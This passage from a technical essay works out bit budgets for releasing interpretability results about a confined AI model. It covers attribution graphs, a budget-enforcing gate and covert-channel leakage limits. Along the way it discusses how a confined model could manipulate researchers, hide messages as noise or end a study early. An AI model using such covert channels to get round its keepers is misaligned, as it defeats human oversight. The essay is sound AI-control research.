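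They tested this on made-up problems with 12 features, of which 2 mattered. There are 66 possible pairs, so identifying the right one takes about 6 bits. An exhaustive search began to succeed at around the number of trials where the estimated information passed 6 bits. A method like LIME's needed more trials, and ordinary regression, which estimates all 12 features, needed even more.

In another experiment, the "model" summed the brightness of the pixels in an astronaut's face and added some noise, and the explanation had to locate the face. With 800 trials, an explanation that treated about 10,000 pixels separately failed, but one that divided the image into about 60 patches succeeded. With 300 trials, accuracy fell sharply as the number of patches rose past 150 toward 300. This is weaker evidence for the theorem than it seems, because the regression used in the experiment does poorly when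 there are about as many unknowns as trials, whether or not the theorem holds.

The theorem gives better evidence that people will fail to identify the important features than that they will succeed, because its capacity includes information about how much each feature matters as well as which ones matter. In the 12-feature problem, a trial that hides nothing gives 3.8 bits about the combined effect of the two important features and no information about which they are. The total can therefore pass 6 bits while the pair is still unknown.

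The calculated threshold can also be too pessimistic for a real model. Karakaya and Ercetin treat a model's departures from a weighted sum as if they were Gaussian noise, which they say gives a lower bound on capacity, so the true capacity could be higher. The theorem also requires an explanation to name the set exactly, so one that gets four words out of five right counts as a failure.

### A cap that also blocks the explanation

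Karakaya and Ercetin write about outsiders who can only query a model. Keepers can run as many trials as they like inside the confinement, so for them the narrow point is the report that reaches the reader. The log₂ N cap gives a simpler version of the theorem for this case. If the report carries at most B bits and every set is equally likely beforehand, the reader's chance of naming the right one is at most

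2ᴮ / (d choose k).

With a 33-bit report, a reader has at most about a 1 in 1,000 chance of naming the right five words out of 1,000. Better software or a more skilled reader cannot raise that maximum. A limit tight enough to stop the model from sending a 43-bit message also stops researchers from learning a 43-bit fact about the model.

Researchers need fewer bits if they ask for less detail, just as larger patches reduced the bits needed for the astronaut's face. Naming five features from a dictionary of 10 million takes 109 bits. If the keepers first sort the dictionary into 1,000 topics, naming five topics takes 43 bits. Prior knowledge also reduces the number of bits needed. Researchers who have narrowed the explanation down to eight candidates need only 3 bits to pick one.

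### How researchers build an attribution graph

An attribution graph is a much larger message than a set of five features, because it also includes the connections between features. To build one, Ameisen and colleagues train a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce the outputs of a language model's MLPs, the blocks that process each token separately. The transcoder does this with features that are mostly inactive. Each feature reads the activations at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones. This shortens the graph, since one feature can replace a chain of near-duplicates.

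Their largest transcoder for an 18-layer research model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token. When they replaced the original MLPs with it, the model's top next-token prediction stayed the same on half of the test prompts. These were fairly hard prompts that the original model got right with less than 80% confidence.

To study a particular prompt, researchers add "error nodes", which supply whatever the features failed to reproduce. They also freeze the attention patterns, which determine how information moves between tokens. The substitute model then gives exactly the original model's output on that prompt, and the strengths of the arrows into each feature add up to its total input. Software calculates these strengths by running gradients backwards from each node. The gradients can stay inside the confinement, since only one number per arrow goes into the graph.

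To prune the full graph, the software ignores the signs of the arrows and scales those leading into each node so that they sum to 1, which gives a table of direct influences, A. Adding up the paths of every length gives the total influence:

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I,

where I is the identity matrix. In the rust example, if "iron" supplies half of the input to "oxidation", and "oxidation" supplies 40% of the input to "say rust", the path from "iron" to "say rust" has a strength of 0.2.

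The software ranks the nodes by their total influence on the predicted words and keeps the top ones that together account for 80% of that influence. It then ranks the remaining arrows in a similar way and keeps 98% of their influence. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one arrow in 500. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) uses the same thresholds, but first limits the calculation to the 7,500 most influential feature nodes so that the graph fits in memory. How much pruning removes depends on the model. In an image generator, *DifFRACT* (2026) reduced the number of nodes 2.4-fold and the number of arrows tenfold, which added about four percentage points to the error.

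### How much each extra node explains

Ameisen and colleagues measure what a graph leaves out with a completeness score, which is the share of the input to the graph's nodes that comes from features and words rather than errors, weighted toward influential nodes. Pruned nodes count as errors. A stricter measure, the replacement score, counts only the influence on the output that starts at the prompt rather than at an error node. For one prompt, an unusually short sentence from a patent office, the graph scored 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement. *CLT-Forge* (2026), an open-source version of the method, reports about 0.95 for completeness and 0.8 for replacement on two smaller models.

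For a prompt that asks the model to complete an acronym, Ameisen and colleagues give the size of the graph at four levels of pruning. The last column below shows the number of bits needed to name the nodes, assuming every node is a feature from a dictionary of 10 million.

| Share of influence kept | Nodes | Completeness | Bits to name the nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 | 530 |
| 80% | 55 | 0.70 | 1,040 |
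| 90% | 137 | 0.83 | 2,410 |
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 | 3,960 |

The most influential nodes add far more completeness per bit than the rest. Going from 27 nodes to 55 takes about 500 bits and raises completeness by 0.12, while going from 137 to 236 takes about 1,560 bits and raises it by only 0.04. Keepers with a small bit budget would do better to release heavily pruned graphs of several prompts than one detailed graph.

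### Counting a whole graph

Suppose an attribution graph has 100 nodes chosen from a dictionary of 10 million features. Choosing them takes log₂(10,000,000 choose 100), or about 1,800 bits. Arrows run only from earlier steps of the computation to later ones, so 100 nodes allow at most 100 × 99 / 2 = 4,950 arrows. Choosing 500 of those takes about 2,300 bits. Rounding each arrow's strength to 8 bits adds another 4,000 bits.

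The table compares this with the same graph before pruning and rounding, assuming ten times as many nodes, 500 times as many arrows and 16-bit strengths.

| Part of the graph | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Which nodes | 14,700 bits | 1,800 bits |
| Which arrows | 499,500 bits | 2,300 bits |
| How strong each arrow is | 4,000,000 bits | 4,000 bits |
| Total | about 4.5 million bits | about 8,100 bits |

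Pruning and rounding together shrink the graph about 550-fold, to roughly the size of a 500-token description from an activation verbaliser. Most of the saving comes from dropping arrows, because this also removes the bits that record their strengths. Coarser rounding, to only four possible strengths (strong or weak, positive or negative), reduces the total to 5,100 bits, and omitting strengths reduces it to 4,100.

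The example is small by current standards. A graph with 300 nodes and 20,000 arrows, which is closer to what Ameisen and colleagues usually get after pruning, takes about 209,000 bits with 8-bit strengths. Real graphs also show which token each feature was active on. For a 20-token prompt, this raises the number of bits needed to name 100 nodes from 1,800 to 2,200. Labels can add more bits than the example graph contains, since 100 new labels of ten tokens each can carry 16,600 bits.

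A typical graph is partly predictable, like ordinary prose, but the keepers still have to count the worst case. They need a fixed maximum size, such as 100 nodes and 500 arrows, because if they define the limit as a share of influence, as the pruning rule does, the number of nodes changes with the prompt. Allowing smaller graphs adds only a few bits, even if each graph has to include its size.

### Getting an explanation for fewer bits

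A large graph may still miss the explanation. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The graph showed that the model answered "B" because a feature marked B as the correct option, but not how the model identified 1945 as the right year. That step depended on attention, which the method freezes. When the model refused a request to write malware that was disguised with scrambled spelling, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so nobody could trace the reason for the refusal.

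Keepers can avoid some of this waste by having the software report the completeness score in one of ten bands, which takes 3.3 bits, before they decide whether to release the graph. That would help with the malware request but might not with the multiple-choice question, because a graph can account for nearly all of its features' inputs and still leave out the reason for the attention pattern.

Researchers rarely want all 100 nodes, so they combine features with similar roles and draw a diagram with a few boxes. Suppose a diagram has five boxes from a fixed list of 1,000 topics, and each of the ten possible arrows is positive, negative or absent. The boxes take 43 bits and the arrows 16, so the diagram carries at most 59 bits, compared with 8,100 for the graph.

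Ameisen and colleagues grouped the features by hand because no automatic method they tried could make all the groupings they needed, but a person who does this has to see the full graph. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) describes software that forms the groups itself. If such software worked well enough inside the confinement, only the 59-bit diagram would have to leave. Researchers could then test the diagram by having the software suppress one group and report whether the model's prediction changed as expected, which would release one bit per test.

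## Setting and enforcing a limit on total output

A five-box diagram takes only 59 bits, but a project with many questions to answer can soon use thousands. The people running it need a way to decide which results are worth releasing and a mechanism that blocks everything else.

### Value per bit

A team in the 2022 SERI MATS programme, which trains AI safety researchers, proposed a rule for this choice in *How Do We Align an AGI Without Getting Socially Engineered?* Researchers should open a channel to the model only if they expect its scientific value per bit to exceed its risk per bit. The team assumed a physically secure box, so most of the remaining danger comes from the channels that researchers open themselves. The model can manipulate researchers through the same channels they use to study it.

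In the team's plan, researchers start with automated tests that report a single percentage. They then run more detailed experiments to look for specific signs of misalignment, followed by coarse interpretability tools and finally finer tools to look for deception. If the model fails at any stage, they retrain it or shelve it, which saves the bits that later stages would have used. Shelving is safer, because retraining until a model passes can select for one that passes because of a flaw in the test.

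The rule sometimes means doing less research. The team argues that, for a sufficiently capable model, researchers should remove an interpretability tool or a person unless the expected benefit of keeping them is high. The post gives the example of Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer. Although nobody had built the chatbot LaMDA to manipulate him, he came to believe it was "a sweet kid", shared confidential information about it and lost his job. A second person who reads the same 100 bits doesn't increase the number of bits released, but may be easier to persuade than the first, which would raise b, the starting chance of harm.

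The post gives no formula for value per bit. One option is to divide the information a result gives about the researchers' question by the maximum number of bits the result can carry. If half of all texts have a property, a one-bit verdict from a probe that is right 95% of the time has a value per bit of 0.71. The 16-bit score behind that verdict has a value per bit of at most 1/16, because the answer to a yes-or-no question contains at most one bit.

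Each extra bit doubles the 2ᵏ bound on the chance of harm, so later bits raise the bound more than earlier ones. A result that justifies its bits early in a project may not justify them later. Keepers should therefore fix the total first, then choose the most valuable results that fit within it.

The team itself doubted that raw bits were the best unit. The same number of bits may be less dangerous if researchers have more time to think about them, and a model might be able to hide its intentions in one kind of result but not in another. The team also expected both value and risk to be hard to predict.

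Wentworth, who mentored the team, replied that a box might at best double a tiny chance of surviving a hostile AI. He would use one if it took little effort, but he thought any serious effort should go into building an AI that doesn't need a box. Another commenter compared boxes to the password on a bank account, which is worth having even though the best criminals could get past it. That commenter was thinking of AI systems near human ability and doubted that any box could hold a superintelligence. Wentworth thought it was a mistake to rely on trial and error to align an AI, whether or not the AI could break out.

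### A program that enforces the budget

One reader of the post pointed out that people know what a box's builders intended it to do, but it may do something else. This is a reason to pass every result through one small program that the keepers can check line by line. For internals research, such a program, or "gate", might work as follows.

Before running an analysis, a researcher tells the gate the form of the result. The gate subtracts the cap for that form from the remaining budget, runs the analysis and releases the answer at a fixed time. The deduction covers every value the result could have taken, even if the answer is the expected one. If the analysis crashes or returns a result that doesn't fit the declared form, the gate releases a default answer such as "no". If the remaining budget is too low, the gate refuses the request. This refusal uses none of the budget because the reader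 could have predicted it from the earlier deductions. A refusal that depended on the answer would count as another possible result.

| Measure | What it guarantees | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed list of N answers | At most log₂ N bits per result | Whether an answer on the list is dangerous |
| Rounding | Fewer possible values | Repeated questions can recover the lost digits |
| Noise the model can't influence | Less leakage, even in the worst case | Repetition can average out the noise |
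| Queries registered in advance | Results can't affect later inputs | The number of bits stays the same |
| One verdict from many checks | At most 1 bit | Which check failed |
| Inputs that reveal little about readers | No limit on bits | General knowledge of psychology still helps a model |

A researcher who learns only whether a score is above a cut-off can move the cut-off and ask again. Sixteen of these yes-or-no answers can recover a 16-bit score, so rounding scores limits what the researcher learns only if the gate counts every question toward the limit on total output.

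Repeating a question also defeats noise. If software flips 40% of verdicts at random, the majority answer from 101 repeats is right about 98% of the time. To prevent this, the gate can store its first noisy answer and return it whenever someone repeats the question. Otherwise it has to count 0.26 bits against the limit for each repeat, up to the one bit that the original verdict could carry. The random numbers must come from a source that the model can neither influence nor predict, or the model could cancel the noise.

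Registering queries in advance stops the readers' reactions from shaping which inputs the model gets next. It also lets reviewers look for dangerous combinations of answers. Researchers can still query saved activations adaptively if they register a decision tree that specifies the next query after each possible answer. For example, a search for the first of 80 layers that shows a property has only 81 possible outcomes, so a reviewer can read them all.

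When researchers expect most checks to pass, the software can run 50 of them and report only whether all 50 passed. This takes one bit instead of 50, but if a check fails, researchers will want to know which one. A report that gives either "all passed" or the number of the first failed check has 51 possible values and takes 5.7 bits.

### Paying only for surprises

Dwork and colleagues designed two algorithms that can answer a long series of adaptive questions while revealing little. An analyst has two sets of data from the same source: a training set, which the analyst can examine freely, and a holdout set, which the analyst can query only through the algorithm.

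With the first algorithm, Thresholdout, the analyst submits a quantity such as a classifier's accuracy, and the algorithm calculates its average on the training and holdout sets. If the averages differ by less than a slightly randomized threshold, the analyst gets the training average, which they already knew, and learns only that the two roughly agree. If the difference is larger, they get the holdout average with noise added, and a budget B falls by one. The algorithm stops answering when the budget reaches zero.

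Suppose the threshold is 4 percentage points and a classifier gets 71% of the training set right. If it gets 70% of the holdout set right, the algorithm will probably return 71%. If it gets only 60% right, the algorithm will probably return a figure close to 60% and reduce the budget.

Dwork and colleagues tested this on 10,000 training examples and 10,000 holdout examples, each with 10,000 random variables and a random label, so no classifier could truly beat 50% accuracy. An analyst who used the holdout set directly, both to help choose 500 variables and to test a classifier built from them, measured an accuracy of over 63%. Thresholdout prevented this error, though the accuracies it reported were off by up to 4 points. When 20 of the variables were related to the labels, the analyst could still find a good classifier using Thresholdout.

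For a confined model, the initial estimates could come from an earlier model that people trust. Researchers would use it to predict how often a probe will flag a set of texts, and the gate would give them a number only if the prediction was clearly wrong. The proofs allow the initial estimates to come from any source.

Thresholdout's noise gives much weaker protection when the records are a confined model's activations. The noise hides the contribution of any single record, and the main guarantee assumes that the records are independent samples. A single network produces all the activations, so a change in the network can alter every record at once.

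Other theorems by Dwork and colleagues give a much lower limit when the records are independent. Suppose there are 10,000 records, and the noise is strong enough that changing one record alters the probability of any set of answers by a factor of at most e^0.1, or about 1.1. If the records are independent, the answers have a max-information of at most 119 bits, with an error allowance of one in a billion. Without independence, the limit is 1,443 bits. Noise doesn't limit the length of an answer, so the gate would still have to round the averages.

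The second algorithm, SparseValidate, relies on counting. The analyst can ask up to m yes-or-no questions about the holdout set, but the algorithm stops after B "yes" answers. The number of possible sequences of answers is therefore at most

(m choose 0) + (m choose 1) + … + (m choose B).

With 1,000 yes-or-no questions and at most five "yes" answers, about 8.3 trillion sequences of answers are possible, so the cap is 43 bits instead of 1,000. If each "yes" also came with a correction in one of ten bands, the cap would be 60 bits.

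This count applies unchanged to internals research because it doesn't depend on independent records or an honest model. The saving, however, requires "yes" answers to be rare. If a probe flags half of all texts and researchers ask about one text at a time, they will reach the limit after about ten questions. They should instead ask whether a prediction has failed, for example whether the probe flags more than 5% of a batch when they expect it to flag 2%. A model that controlled its results could trigger five "yes" answers at once and end the study early, but it couldn't send more than 43 bits.

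### How leaks add up

The keepers can add the limits on successive results into one total, whether those limits come from counting or from noise, because Dwork and colleagues proved that max-information adds up across both kinds. They also have to add up the error allowances.

Each model has to have a single budget that covers everyone who studies it, because researchers share what they learn. Ten researchers who each receive 100 bits may have 1,000 different bits between them, which they can combine in a single meeting or a shared notebook. Replacing the staff doesn't reset the total if the newcomers read the old notes. Two laboratories that study copies of the same model and publish their findings also share one budget.

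Keeping readers apart can greatly lower the bound on the risk of harm. Suppose ten people each receive 10 bits, b is one in a billion for each of them, and one misled reader is enough to cause harm. If they share nothing, each has at most about a one in a million chance of causing harm, so the total risk is at most about one in 100,000. If they pool their results, there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible messages, and the bound exceeds 1 and no longer limits the risk. Separate readers can still cause harm together if their actions combine, as with two valves that are dangerous only when both are open.

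A paper that repeats results the keepers have already counted doesn't increase the total number of bits, but it lets more people see those results. If each of a million readers independently has a one in a billion chance of acting harmfully on the same message, the chance that at least one does so is about 1 in 1,000. The paper may also end up in the training data of later models, which would give those models more information about the researchers and their tests.

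### Official limits on covert channels

The US Department of Defense's 1980s standard for computers that held classified information includes a section on how much leakage to tolerate. *A Guideline on Covert Channels* classifies a channel's bandwidth as "high" above 100 bits per second, because many terminals ran at about that speed, and accepts channels below 1 bit per second in most settings. Where possible, a system should be able to record the use of any channel that can exceed one bit in ten seconds.

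Gligor (1993), in *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems*, explains how evaluators should measure these rates. They assume that there is no noise, that no other programs are running, and that the sender and receiver use the fastest operations available and lose no time synchronizing. They then count N(t), the number of different messages that take exactly time t to send, and calculate

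C = the limit of log₂ N(t) / t as t grows.

Suppose a 0 takes one second to send and a 1 takes two. Every message begins with one or the other, so the number of messages that take exactly t seconds is N(t) = N(t − 1) + N(t − 2). This number grows by a factor of about 1.618 each second, which gives a capacity of 0.69 bits per second. On one real system, a channel that depended on whether a table of files was full had a capacity of about 48 bits per second, and another that depended on whether a directory was empty had a capacity of about 0.5 bits per second.

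These official limits are far too loose for a confined model. At 1 bit per second, a covert channel would use up a 1,000-bit budget in less than 17 minutes. At 0.1 bits per second, the standard's threshold for recording, it would leak more than 3 million bits in a year.

Gligor says that no specific policy justifies the official figures, and recommends setting limits according to the threat. A channel of 10,000 bits per second takes about 200 seconds to leak one satellite image, which may be tolerable on a system that holds 10,000 images. A channel of 0.1 bits per second can leak a 64-bit encryption key in under 11 minutes. If the key remains valid for eight hours, Gligor suggests a limit of about 0.002 bits per second. The case of a confined model is closer to that of the key, since even a short message may do harm.

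Measures of bandwidth normally apply to channels that can run indefinitely. Gligor notes that a channel that transfers a fixed amount of data and then disappears can still be a threat if the amount is large. An internals study is closer to this second kind, so its keepers need to limit the total output. They can also limit the rate, which gives researchers time to think, as the SERI MATS team wanted. Gligor also points out that a sender can encrypt a message so that auditors can't tell it from noise. Keepers who searched a log of probe verdicts for hidden messages would have the same problem, which makes recording every result less useful.

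### The speed of human thought

Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate that people perceive, think and act at about 10 bits per second. A fast typist reaches this rate by typing two five-character words a second, with each character carrying about one bit because English is so predictable. Other activities range from about 5 bits per second for memorizing binary digits to as many as 50 for recognizing objects. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that these figures count only the choices that affect a task's outcome, such as which key a typist presses but not how hard.

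The estimate of 10 bits per second describes how people perform on tasks with a known goal and doesn't prove a maximum, so the keepers can't safely use it to decide how many bits to count against the limit. If a researcher looks at an 8,100-bit attribution graph for 100 seconds, the estimate implies that they absorb only 1,000 bits. But Zheng and Meister's own range for reading English is 28 to 45 bits per second, so the researcher might absorb up to 4,500 bits. The estimate also leaves out anything people take in unconsciously, though Zheng and Meister argue that this amounts to very little.

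How fast people read doesn't limit how much data they can store. A researcher can copy a million-bit file almost instantly without reading any of it. Afterwards, a hundred colleagues can each read a different part, or someone can search the file, run it as a program or give it to another AI. The gate therefore has to count every bit in a file toward the limit, including bits that nobody is likely to read.

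### A ledger for 1,000 bits

Suppose the keepers allow 1,000 bits for an entire study. The gate can enforce this total, but 1,000 bits is far too many for the 2ᵏ bound to guarantee anything about human readers. The illustrative ledger below uses the bit counts calculated in earlier sections and follows the SERI MATS team's advice to begin with summary tests.

| Stage | Results | Most bits they can carry |
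|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 predictions about summary statistics, stopping after five failures | 43 |
| 1 | Whether each of 20 probes beats its control task | 20 |
| 2 | 200 probe verdicts | 200 |
| 2 | 20 probe scores, each in one of ten bands | 67 |
| 3 | 30 labels from a public list of 1,000 topics | 299 |
| 4 | Five diagrams with five boxes each | 295 |
| 4 | 25 tests of the diagrams | 25 |
| End | Number of crashed runs, up to 255 | 8 |
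| | Reserve | 43 |
| | Total | 1,000 |

If the model fails the first stage and the keepers shelve it, readers have received at most 63 bits. The labels and diagrams take up more than half the budget, but they are the results most likely to show researchers something they hadn't thought to test. If the keepers used the whole budget on one kind of result, it would cover 1,000 verdicts, 301 banded scores, 100 labels from the list or 16 diagrams.

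Most attribution graphs use too many bits. A graph of 20 features from a dictionary of 10 million, with 30 arrows marked positive or negative, takes about 550 bits if readers already have the labels. New ten-token labels for the 20 features would take another 3,300 bits. The budget would allow about 60 tokens of free text, or two or three sentences, so it rules out ordinary use of an activation verbaliser. It also rules out publishing a probe's direction, even if only the signs of its entries are given, and releasing score files for other groups to reanalyse. Instead, the reserve could cover other groups' checking programs, at one bit each.

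Much everyday research would also be impossible. Researchers would have to study a probe's mistakes token by token on a model they already trust, and use only the finished probe on the confined one. The SERI MATS team also recommends learning as much as possible from less capable models first, but warns that the findings may not hold for a more capable one. The keepers could use part of the first stage to check whether they do.
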